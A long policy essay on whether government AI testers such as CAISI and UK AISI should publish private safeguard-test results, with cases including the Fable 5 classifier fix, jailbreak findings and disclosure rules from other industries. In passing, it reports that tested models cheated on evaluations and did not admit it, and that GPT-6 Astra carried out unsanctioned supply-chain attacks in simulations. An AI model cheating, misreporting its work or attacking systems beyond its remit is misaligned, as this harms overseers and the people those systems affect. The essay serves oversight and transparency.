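OpenAI gave a different account, saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune, Forlini's magazine, that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It has not disclosed specifics, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. In a joint letter, the researchers denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with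 METR or giving outside auditors less access.

Outsiders can't settle this from what either side has published. OpenAI has to be able to enforce its rules on confidential information, and an employee who helps an evaluator can still break them. METR released its report in late August, weeks before the dismissals, so the dismissals could not have changed what it wrote. But they may affect later tests even if OpenAI's account is right. Employees who don't know what Korbak did wrong may tell the next evaluator less than the rules allow. The evaluator would then miss some findings, and nobody would record a redaction.

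SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who report serious dangers or breaches of the act to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the authority to deal with them. This protection does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, so an employee who knew that a company had misquoted CAISI would be safer telling the attorney general than METR.

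### The case for relying on developers

Developers know their systems better than any visiting tester. They know which classifier was running on a given day and which known weaknesses they have already repaired, so they can sometimes see that a tester's result came from a faulty setup. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants outside evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. But a developer's knowledge also has limits. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed to notice a gap in one of its classifiers for eleven months.

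That disclosure is also evidence of candour. The company retroactively gave one category of chemical and biological risk a worse rating because of the gap, and few outsiders could have found the problem. OpenAI reported that UK AISI had broken the safeguards of GPT-5.5 in six hours and those of GPT-5.6 in every round. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, was at first sceptical of such reports in *Anthropic Risk Report*, but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. He called the August report a moderately positive update, assuming Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

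Outsiders cannot check that assumption directly. The closest available check is METR's comparison of the public and private versions of the August report, and its result was mixed. Anthropic had softened an important estimate in the public version, but it had also given the private version to an evaluator who could disclose the change, which a company intent on deceiving people would be unlikely to do.

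The strongest argument for relying on developers is that the public often has no other source. CAISI has published nothing about the Fable 5 fix, and without Anthropic's post the public might not know that CAISI's researchers tested it. A paraphrase from an interested party is weak evidence, but readers can discount it, and it gives journalists and members of Congress something specific to ask about. The lack of other sources also limits how much stricter penalties would help, because a developer that faces a large fine for misreporting a test and has no duty to mention it is safest saying nothing.

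## Reasons for keeping test results private

CAISI's researchers tested the Fable 5 fix a few weeks after the White House had reportedly told the center to stop publishing. On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, lists Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials.

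The Journal relied on unnamed sources, so outsiders don't know the direction's exact wording. The newspaper connected the pause with growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In the reply that Gizmodo quotes, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Some officials also thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The pause may therefore have been as much about who speaks for the government on AI as about what attackers might learn.

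Less information about CAISI was already available to the public. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and did not explain why.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides whether a model counts after consulting Cairncross and others. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director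 of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

The departments are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, reads this as letting the NSA director decide when sharing is appropriate, but the wording is less clear than that. The sentence about the director refers to "such a determination", which most naturally means the decision about which models are covered, and the three departments are jointly responsible for sharing. The NSA has considerable influence under either reading, because the War Department acts through it. Neither reading requires anyone to tell the public anything.

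Under the same section, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This access is subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements. Hickok (2026) conceded in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that few people would object to the order's security measures in isolation.

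The order does not require CAISI to stop publishing. Its classified process is for cyber capabilities, and that section does not mention safeguards or biology. A test of whether Fable 5's new classifier blocks an attack falls outside that wording, so the reported pause was broader than the order it was meant to serve. The pause has also outlasted its obvious reason, since the 60 days ended on 1 August and the White House said two days later that it had finalised the voluntary framework.

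### Senator Budd's letter

Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. He agreed that the government should protect critical infrastructure and that the NSA's expertise was essential, but argued that published findings help later researchers and the companies that build models. He asked the two officials to let CAISI continue its work and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published".

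Senator Ted Budd's office released the letter four days later, on 30 June, under a firmer headline, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic published its post the same day, giving CAISI's verdict in the company's own words.

The letter's requests could easily be met without publishing anything about an American model. Both of Budd's examples of useful CAISI research were about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and he valued them partly because they steered American businesses away from unsafe Chinese systems.

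Other members of Congress have since focused on CAISI's powers and budget. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in the last week of June, calls for a study of whether the center should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority and money. Some lawmakers wanted funding closer to the $100 million in a broader draft bill, but a procedural ceiling blocked their amendments. Transformer does not list a duty to publish test results among either bill's provisions. If the center were established in law, it could resist a future pause more easily, but it could still keep its results private.

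### What CAISI went on publishing

CAISI's reports resumed within six weeks. CAISI finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. A joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed on 23 July. A report on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out on 17 September.

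CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is 21 pages long and contains most of what is missing from the public record on Fable 5. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious cyber requests, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the model refused most of them in both cases. It never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop a working exploit step by step. CAISI described the configurations, token budgets and grading, and warned that anyone who runs the model themselves can remove its safeguards completely.

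The report also contains results for American models, which CAISI used for comparison. On ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into an attack, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 38.1%, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. CAISI also tested the safeguards on the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found that they blocked more sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2's did. Fable 5 is not in the comparison, perhaps only because it had been back on the market for just a week when CAISI finished.

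The text of *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives American results only as averages for unnamed models. It reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, on none of 41 tasks. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

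CAISI appears to have published no report devoted to an American frontier model since June. In early December, NIST's list of the center's posts showed the three assessments of Chinese models, followed by guidance on evaluation and on responding to incidents. This pattern began before the halt. CAISI published an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, between two reports on DeepSeek, but had published none on an American model since the joint work of 2024.

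### Is this selective disclosure?

Selective disclosure means deciding what to publish according to what the results show. CAISI's reports divide by the developer's nationality, but outsiders can't tell whether the results influenced what CAISI published, because they don't have the unpublished ones.

There are innocent explanations for the division. Assessing foreign systems is one of CAISI's listed tasks. CAISI also downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it needed no permission from Z.ai and had no confidentiality agreement with the company. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so a public warning may be the only useful response to a bad result, whereas an American company can change its classifier after a private warning.

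These explanations don't account for everything. CAISI tested the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 through cloud services and published the results in a report about a Chinese model. It could have published the same results in a report about the American models. Instead, CAISI's reports present American models mainly as the standard that Chinese models fall short of, and American companies can use this comparison. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cited CAISI's report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post for Anthropic, and wrote that simple techniques beat GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never beat Claude's.

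Showing that officials chose which reports to publish based on their results would require an unfavourable report on an American model that they held back while releasing a favourable one. No such report has come to light. But the halt can have a similar effect even if officials never made that choice, because it stopped CAISI from publishing and left developers to choose which of its findings to pass on.

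### Five parts of a test result

The case for secrecy is stronger for some parts of a test than for others. Suppose again that older pupils test the maths tutor. The attack method is the paragraph that makes the tutor reveal answers. The data are the exercises the pupils tried and the tutor's replies. The design is how many pupils took part, for how long and with what access. The verdict is how well the tutor resisted. The fact that a test took place could also be kept private.

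The table gives a rough judgement of how far five common reasons for secrecy apply to tests of safeguards in products already on sale.

| Reason for secrecy | Attack method | Data | Test design | Verdict | Fact of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It would teach attackers | Yes, while the attack works anywhere | Mostly | Slightly | Slightly | No |
| It would expose trade secrets | Sometimes | The developer's documents and logs | Slightly | No | No |
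| It would reveal what the state knows | If classified | If classified | If classified | Sometimes | Rarely |
| It would spoil the test for reuse | Yes | Yes | Slightly | No | No |
| Developers would withdraw access | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

### Teaching attackers

Other people can use a working jailbreak, so publishing it before the developer has blocked it would be reckless. The same goes for the answers it produced if they contain usable instructions. Software researchers commonly tell the vendor about a flaw first, then publish once there is a patch. In 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre looked into how far this practice could apply to AI safeguards, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

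A patch normally ends the need for secrecy, because an attack that has been fixed is useless against that product. It is therefore a little awkward for a developer to announce a successful fix and still keep the old attack secret. The developer may have good reasons. The fix may stop the exact wording but miss a close variant, or the attack may work on a competitor's model. If the fix blocks 99% of attempts, a patient attacker could also get the original through by repeating it. But a developer who gives any of these reasons is admitting that the fix has limits or that the attack works elsewhere, and readers have reason to ask which applies.

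The argument for privacy is much weaker for a test's overall verdict. If CAISI had published that its experts needed two days to get past Fable 5's classifiers, attackers would have learned that the classifiers can be bypassed, which Anthropic had already said in the system card. They might also have learned that a bypass takes longer than most of them are willing to spend.

CAISI's reports on Chinese models make it hard to justify withholding verdicts on American ones on the grounds that publication could help attackers. CAISI publicly reported that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and earlier that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits without refusing. A criminal could use that information immediately, because he can download the model and no one can cut off his access. The government must have thought that warning defenders was worth this risk. The risk would be lower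 for a model whose developer can still fix it.

### Trade secrets

A tester with deep access learns details that competitors would pay for, such as how a classifier works, what its thresholds are and which requests it is trained to catch. Developers can reasonably insist that testers keep all of this confidential. The same can apply to an attack method that works only because of some detail in the classifier's design.

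Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold facts about the tester's own work, such as the number of attempts CAISI made, the hours it spent and how many attacks succeeded. It is hard to see how OpenAI could use them to build a better classifier. Anthropic might lose customers over a poor result, but a fact isn't a trade secret just because it is embarrassing. Companies may also want to hide the existence of an unreleased model, as probably happened with the one that UK AISI called DERWENT. That reason no longer applies once the model goes on sale, and Fable 5 had been on sale before CAISI tested the fix.

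### What the state knows

National security can justify withholding more than the other reasons can. If a benchmark were built from flaws that only the NSA has found, publishing its questions would be dangerous. Even a general description of it could reveal which attacks American intelligence can carry out or fears most. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for Congress, notes that the order treats AI as both "a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". An agency that sees a model as a strategic asset may not want rivals to know exactly how capable the model is.

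Yet the government has not been consistent about this. Concern about the misuse of Mythos and other models reportedly led to the June pause. Five weeks later, CAISI published Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench, the highest in its table, from runs with the system's safeguards switched off. The benchmark is public, so the score revealed no secret flaws, and someone evidently decided that this kind of score could be released.

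Protecting classified information is a weak reason to withhold the test results for the Fable 5 fix, unless the test was unusual. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, and the technique it presumably tried came from researchers at Amazon. If CAISI also used classified attacks, it could have left those out and reported the rest.

### Tests that wear out

Developers train models on text from the internet, which can include published tests. A model may then score well because it has seen the answers. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 look like an example. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, the model scored 75.3%, about 6 points behind GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, it scored 41.7%, 36 points behind GPT-5.5. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below even Opus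 4.6 on PortBench. The two tests differ in difficulty and content, so exposure to the public one may not fully explain why GLM-5.2 was further behind on the private one.

Developers ought to train their safeguard classifiers on known attacks, so publishing attacks may make every product safer. But published attacks can no longer serve as unseen tests. In CAISI's tests of agent hijacking, where hidden instructions in an email or document take over an AI assistant, none of 31 public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that searches for new attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 withstood fewer rounds of these attacks than the American models did. A tester with such a system can publish its old attacks and generate new ones for later tests.

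These reasons do not justify hiding the verdict or the design of the test. CAISI published the size of its private set of malicious cyber requests, the kinds of activity they covered and how it graded the answers. It did not publish the requests themselves, so it can still use them to test the next model.

### Losing access

Keeping access to a developer's models is a reason that could justify complete secrecy, because the developer could object to the release of anything, including the news that a test took place, and withhold its next model. It is also the only one of the five reasons that doesn't depend on harm from the information itself. If a tester keeps a bad verdict private to stay on good terms with the developer, the public doesn't learn the result it most needs, and the developer has in effect given the tester access in exchange for silence.

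How real the danger is depends on how developers react to bad publicity, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested several times. In July 2026 it reported that every model it had checked for cheating on its tests had tried to cheat, and that the models often did not admit it when asked. Its most pointed report on a single American product is *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which it published with a technical report on 28 September.

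The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, after several incidents in which AI systems had attacked real targets during cyber evaluations. It gave the model an ordinary cyber evaluation and used other language models to simulate everything around it, so that no attack could reach a real system. Astra took part in unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

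OpenAI probably disliked that headline, but it kept working with the institute. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, for which it used versions of the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers can't get these versions, so OpenAI presumably supplied them.

The access disputes of that autumn complicate this evidence only a little. The institute published the Astra report four days after news of the White House's request broke, when it had strong reason to avoid annoying Americans. It soon regained its access, and nobody has produced evidence that the request was a punishment for its reports. Still, one developer's tolerance is limited evidence, and the episode may make the institute more cautious next time.

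The larger weakness is that some of the unfavorable results were already public. In early September, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described UK AISI's finding that Astra took malicious actions up to 12% of the time when it was unclear whether the internet was off limits. The later figure of 29.2% may come from a different setting, so the difference doesn't show that anyone had softened the first figure. OpenAI had also reported the GPT-5.5 jailbreak a week before UK AISI did.

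The Astra findings were also easier to publish than a jailbreak would have been, because the model misbehaved without anyone tricking it and so the report gave attackers no method to copy. When UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, it left OpenAI to describe the findings publicly.

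## What should be disclosed about a test that stays private

The good reasons for secrecy mostly apply to attack methods and raw data. A tester can keep those private and still tell the public who tested what, for how long and with what result. People who accept this may still disagree about when and how much to publish, and whether the tester or the developer should do it.

### Five possible rules

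A disclosure rule matters most when a developer would rather say nothing, so it helps to ask what each rule would have required the developer to disclose about a bad result. UK AISI's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 are a useful example because the public knows about them only through OpenAI's system card.

Full publication suits a benchmark score better than a jailbreak. Had it been required here, UK AISI would have released its prompts, the model's answers and its whole analysis, and anyone could have checked the work or copied it. Even if the prompts no longer worked, they would have been a good place to start looking for similar jailbreaks.

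The tester could instead publish a summary and put the rest in a confidential annex. UK AISI would then have published its finding, but not the prompts, whether or not OpenAI wanted it to. But outsiders can't tell whether the summary matches the annex, so someone with no stake in the result has to read both, as METR did for Anthropic's August risk report.

Delayed publication comes from software security. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor patches it in time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch. Otherwise, it publishes when the 90 days end. If the government had treated Amazon's technique this way, counting from 11 June, the deadline for a fix would have been 9 September. A jailbreak is harder to declare fixed than a software flaw, since a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts still lets some through.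 If publication waited for a complete fix, it might never happen. A fixed deadline avoids this, but it sometimes means publishing an attack that still works a little.

Disclosure only to regulators or legislators allows the fullest evidence, including classified material. In California, large developers already send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, and these summaries are exempt from public-records requests. But a regulator may have its own reasons to keep evidence private, as the Commerce Department would if a test cast doubt on its handling of Fable 5. Members of Congress are busy, and few of them can judge a red-team report. This kind of disclosure works much better if the people who see the evidence may say publicly whether the developer described it fairly.

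The last possibility is to let developers decide what to disclose, which is roughly how things work in the United States now. This requires nothing of the government, and developers have no reason to object. OpenAI's candour about GPT-5.6 shows that a developer can disclose bad results voluntarily. But a less candid company could have left out the same result, and readers would have had no way to notice.

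Combining these options looks better than using any one alone. The tester would publish a short statement about every test, and an outside reader would compare it with the confidential report. On a fixed date, the tester would publish any parts of the report that had become harmless.

### What other industries publish

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. The manufacturer writes a "security target", which lists the product's security claims and the conditions under which they should hold, and pays a licensed laboratory to test the claims. The laboratory sends a confidential technical report to a certification body, usually a government agency. That body then publishes its own shorter report and the security target, which is sometimes edited. A buyer can look up the exact product version tested, the laboratory,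 the claims and the conditions.

The scheme also defines its terms for strength. Evaluators add up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that an attack would take, and the total determines whether the product resists attackers of "basic", "moderate" or "high" potential. Unlike "extraordinarily strong", "high" has a definition that a buyer can look up.

Common Criteria would be far too slow for AI safeguards. An evaluation often takes many months and covers one version, but Anthropic trained and released its June classifier in under three weeks and replaced its biology classifier five weeks later. Buyers also see mainly the successes, because a manufacturer whose product is doing badly in evaluation can usually withdraw quietly.

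The European Medicines Agency publishes the clinical reports companies submit with their applications, including applications that it refuses or the company withdraws, under a policy that took effect in 2015. The agency suspended most of this work in 2018 and resumed it in 2023. Companies may propose redactions to protect commercial secrets, but the agency decides whether to accept them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to keep its rejection letters secret and leave companies to describe them, much as Anthropic described CAISI's verdict. In a 2015 paper in *The BMJ*, Lurie and colleagues, who worked at the FDA, compared 61 such letters with the companies' announcements. The companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters. The letters contained 687 statements about the drugs' shortcomings, and the press releases matched 93 of them. Seven letters reported higher death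 rates among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 old letters, and that September it promised to release new ones promptly.

AI developers may be more forthcoming than those drug companies were, but nobody can make the same comparison while the government's findings stay private. The medical model only partly fits AI, because a report on a jailbreak may help someone defeat a safeguard, whereas a trial report can't make a drug stop working. Drug companies also have to submit their data to sell a product, so the regulator can publish the data without fearing that the companies will stay away.

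Bank supervisors publish some results and keep others secret. Every year the Federal Reserve publishes how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession, along with the details of that recession. The ratings that examiners give a bank's management and overall soundness are confidential, partly because a bad one could start a run. Even a bank with an excellent rating is not allowed to advertise it, so customers can't infer anything from a bank's silence.

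The same rule would have stopped Anthropic from citing CAISI at all, which seems a pity, since weak evidence is better than none. A milder version would let a developer cite a government test only if the tester published its own statement at the same time. This would add little work, because it requires nothing when the developer doesn't cite the test, but for the same reason it would do little to bring out bad results.

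Bank secrecy is a poor precedent for hiding a weak safeguard. Depositors who withdraw their money can bring down a bank for everyone else, but customers who leave a chatbot over its safeguards don't bring it down for other users. The Federal Reserve can also compel banks to hand over data, and it tests them all against the same hypothetical recession. AI testers can't compel companies to hand over data, and they have no common scenario. Even in banking, secrecy gives way after a disaster. Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve published confidential records of how it had supervised the bank.

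### What the law requires

As of December 2026, no American law on frontier AI appears to require CAISI to tell the public that it tested a fix. Developers have some duties, but these don't include reporting what a government tester found.

Among the laws in force, California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring disclosure of private tests. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a report whenever it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an old one. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". CAISI is presumably a third party, though the act doesn't define the term. A developer could probably comply by writing that outside evaluators took part in some of the assessments, without naming them or separating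 their findings from its own.

The June fix may fall outside the act. Anthropic announced a new classifier but no change to the underlying model, and the act lets each developer set its own criteria for when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

SB 53 has a better rule on redactions. A developer that removes a trade secret or security detail from a required document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material, and keep the original for five years. But the rule covers only documents that developers publish to comply with that part of the act, which probably excludes Anthropic's post of 30 June.

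An earlier version of the bill would have gone further. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes amendments under which outsiders would have audited developers every year, starting in 2030, to see whether they followed their own safety protocols. The enacted version has no such requirement. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), quoting California's own expert report on the need for independent verification. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, are kinder to the act. They call it a critical first step, though they too want California to strengthen its system of outside assessment. (One of them has since joined Anthropic as an executive.)

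SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds the audits that California dropped. It will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with enough access could compare a developer's claims about a government test with the tester's report, though the fix might be a year old by the time of the audit. Both laws regulate developers, and a state probably could not order a federal body like CAISI to publish its results.

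This pattern reflects which state bills became law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding ones failed and that the more modest ones, which mirror existing industry practice, became law. Under that practice, companies choose what to say about outside tests.

The European Union requires more disclosure, but most of it isn't public. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, they send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. They must include any available reports by independent external evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The companies publish a summarised version at most, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess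 or reduce the risks.

Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. If CAISI wrote a report on Fable 5 and gave Anthropic a copy, the AI Office might be able to get it, but Europeans might still not learn what was in it.

Three bills in Congress would make testing compulsory or give the government power over releases. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider the strongest to be the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The other two bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would leave testing to independent verification organisations.

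The sponsors of SAFE promise "increased transparency from frontier labs" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But neither their announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions a duty for the government's evaluators to publish what they find. A draft that gave officials deep access and let them keep every result private would make models safer without making safety claims easier to check. In a September letter posted by ARI (2026), a coalition that included FAR.AI asked the Senate for independent and "transparent" evaluations.

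The White House accord may let outsiders see the private test results sooner. Its six signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Still, Anthropic's auditor could ask to see whatever the company has from CAISI and say whether "extraordinarily strong" is a fair summary.

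### Reporting standards

Researchers have begun to write down what a good report of an AI test should contain. The most developed checklist is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A reader gives a developer's report one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets and none for the rest. Its creators tried the checklist on existing model reports to make sure the wording was clear and asked outside experts to review it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, partly to learn which recommendations developers would find hard to follow.

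STREAM is for capability tests, so it needs some changes for safeguard tests. Red-teamers have no fixed set of questions to work through, as they would in a benchmark, so a reader needs to know why they gave up when they did. Martino Lena proposes that developers disclose choices such as when to stop testing and what counts as a conclusive result, using a public classification that doesn't dictate those choices.

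Auditing standards focus more on how much the outsider got to see. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. They argue that even the best outside assessments of AI lack things that are standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. Including the level in a public statement could be useful. If someone other than Anthropic assigned it, readers would know whether CAISI had tested Fable 5 for an afternoon or gone through Anthropic's logs.

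### Proving a result without showing it

A tester can use cryptography to commit to a report without publishing it. The simplest tool is a digital fingerprint, or hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to make a second file with the same string.

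Suppose CAISI had finished a report on Fable 5 on 29 June. It could have posted the file's fingerprint that day without revealing the contents, but it would have had to add a long random string to the file first. Without the string, if the file contained only the word "pass" or "fail", an outsider could fingerprint both words and see which one matched. If CAISI released the file in 2028, anyone could compute the fingerprint again, and a match would show that nobody had changed the report since 29 June.

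A fingerprint can show that a report has not changed since the fingerprint was posted, but not that the report was careful. Someone could also write two reports with opposite conclusions, post both fingerprints and later release whichever report was more convenient. A public register with one numbered entry per test would make this difficult. Posting the fingerprint of the test plan before the test begins would be even more useful, because the testers could not then quietly change what counts as a success. CAISI could also fingerprint each page separately, which would let it release the page with the counts and withhold the page with the prompts.

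Secure hardware could show that a number came from a particular test. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read, and sign a statement of which program ran. Anthropic would load its model and classifiers, and CAISI would load its attacks and the software that grades the answers. The processor would run the attacks and release only an agreed result, such as "3 of 400 succeeded", along with fingerprints of everything it had used. CAISI could reuse the attacks because Anthropic would never see them, and the model's inner workings would stay hidden from CAISI.

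Testing inside a sealed area of a processor suits a fixed list of attacks much better than a skilled red-teamer, who has to read the answers to decide what to try next. It also relies on the chip maker and on grading software that can't be fooled. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from these sealed areas. The result would apply only to the configuration tested there, so Anthropic would still have to show that its customers were getting the same one.

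CAISI took a step in this direction on 27 March 2026, when it agreed to do research with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for working with confidential data, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). OpenMined's main tool, PySyft, lets researchers analyse non-public information without seeing or copying it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. Typically, a researcher writes code using made-up sample data and sends the code to the owner of the real data. The owner checks the code, runs it on the real data and returns the answer.

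An outside statistician could use such a tool to recount the successful attacks in CAISI's logs without reading any of the prompts. But the owner of the logs approves each request and could turn down an inconvenient one. NIST's examples of possible uses cover productivity and effects on workers, not safeguards. Its list of CAISI's posts includes no results from the project so far.

None of these techniques can prove that the testers tried hard.

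### A minimal statement, filled in for Fable 5

A useful public statement about a private test needs about nine entries. The table uses public facts to fill them in for CAISI's test of Fable 5 and gives each a grade on STREAM's scale. The grades are a matter of judgement.

| Entry | What is public | What is blank | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Researchers from CAISI | How many, and whether they spoke for the center | 1 |
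| Dates | For the new classifier, some time between 12 and 30 June 2026 | The actual days | 0.5 |
| Configuration | Fable 5's "prior and new safeguards" | Classifier versions, and whether other defences were switched on | 0.5 |
| Claim tested | Nothing | **Blank** | 0 |
| Effort and access | Nothing | **Blank** | 0 |
| Result | "Extraordinarily strong", in Anthropic's paraphrase | Attempts, successes and any comparison | 0.5 |
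| Limits | Nothing | **Blank** | 0 |
| What the tester withheld, and why | Nothing | **Blank**, including whether a written report exists | 0 |
| Who approved the wording | Nothing | **Blank** | 0 |

That is 2.5 points out of 9. UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 would get about 6 on the same scale. OpenAI and UK AISI disclosed the aim, the effort, the result and the main limitation, but not the exact dates, what they had withheld or who approved the wording. So a government test of an American model can be reported fairly well while the model is still new.

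A complete statement need not be long. Here is one for Fable 5 in which every detail of the test is invented:

> Four CAISI researchers tested whether the technique in Amazon's report still works on Claude Fable 5, and whether they could find a universal cyber jailbreak. They spent 130 hours in total, from 22 to 26 June 2026, testing the launch classifier and the one Anthropic released on 1 July. They could see classifier scores, and account bans were off. Amazon's technique succeeded in 310 of 400 attempts on the old classifier and 3 of 400 on the new one, where reworded versions succeeded in 11 of 400. The researchers found no universal jailbreak before their time ran out. They did not test biology. CAISI is withholding the prompts because they may work on other models. CAISI wrote this statement, and Anthropic checked it for factual errors.

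An attacker would learn very little from this. A reader would learn that the fix made a large difference, that the original technique's true success rate is probably below 1.9%, and that rewording helps an attacker somewhat. The reader would also know not to rely on the test for anything to do with biology.

### Cost, security and access

CAISI is small, and every report takes time away from testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related point about a proposal for compulsory CAISI tests before release. A developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff to test on time.

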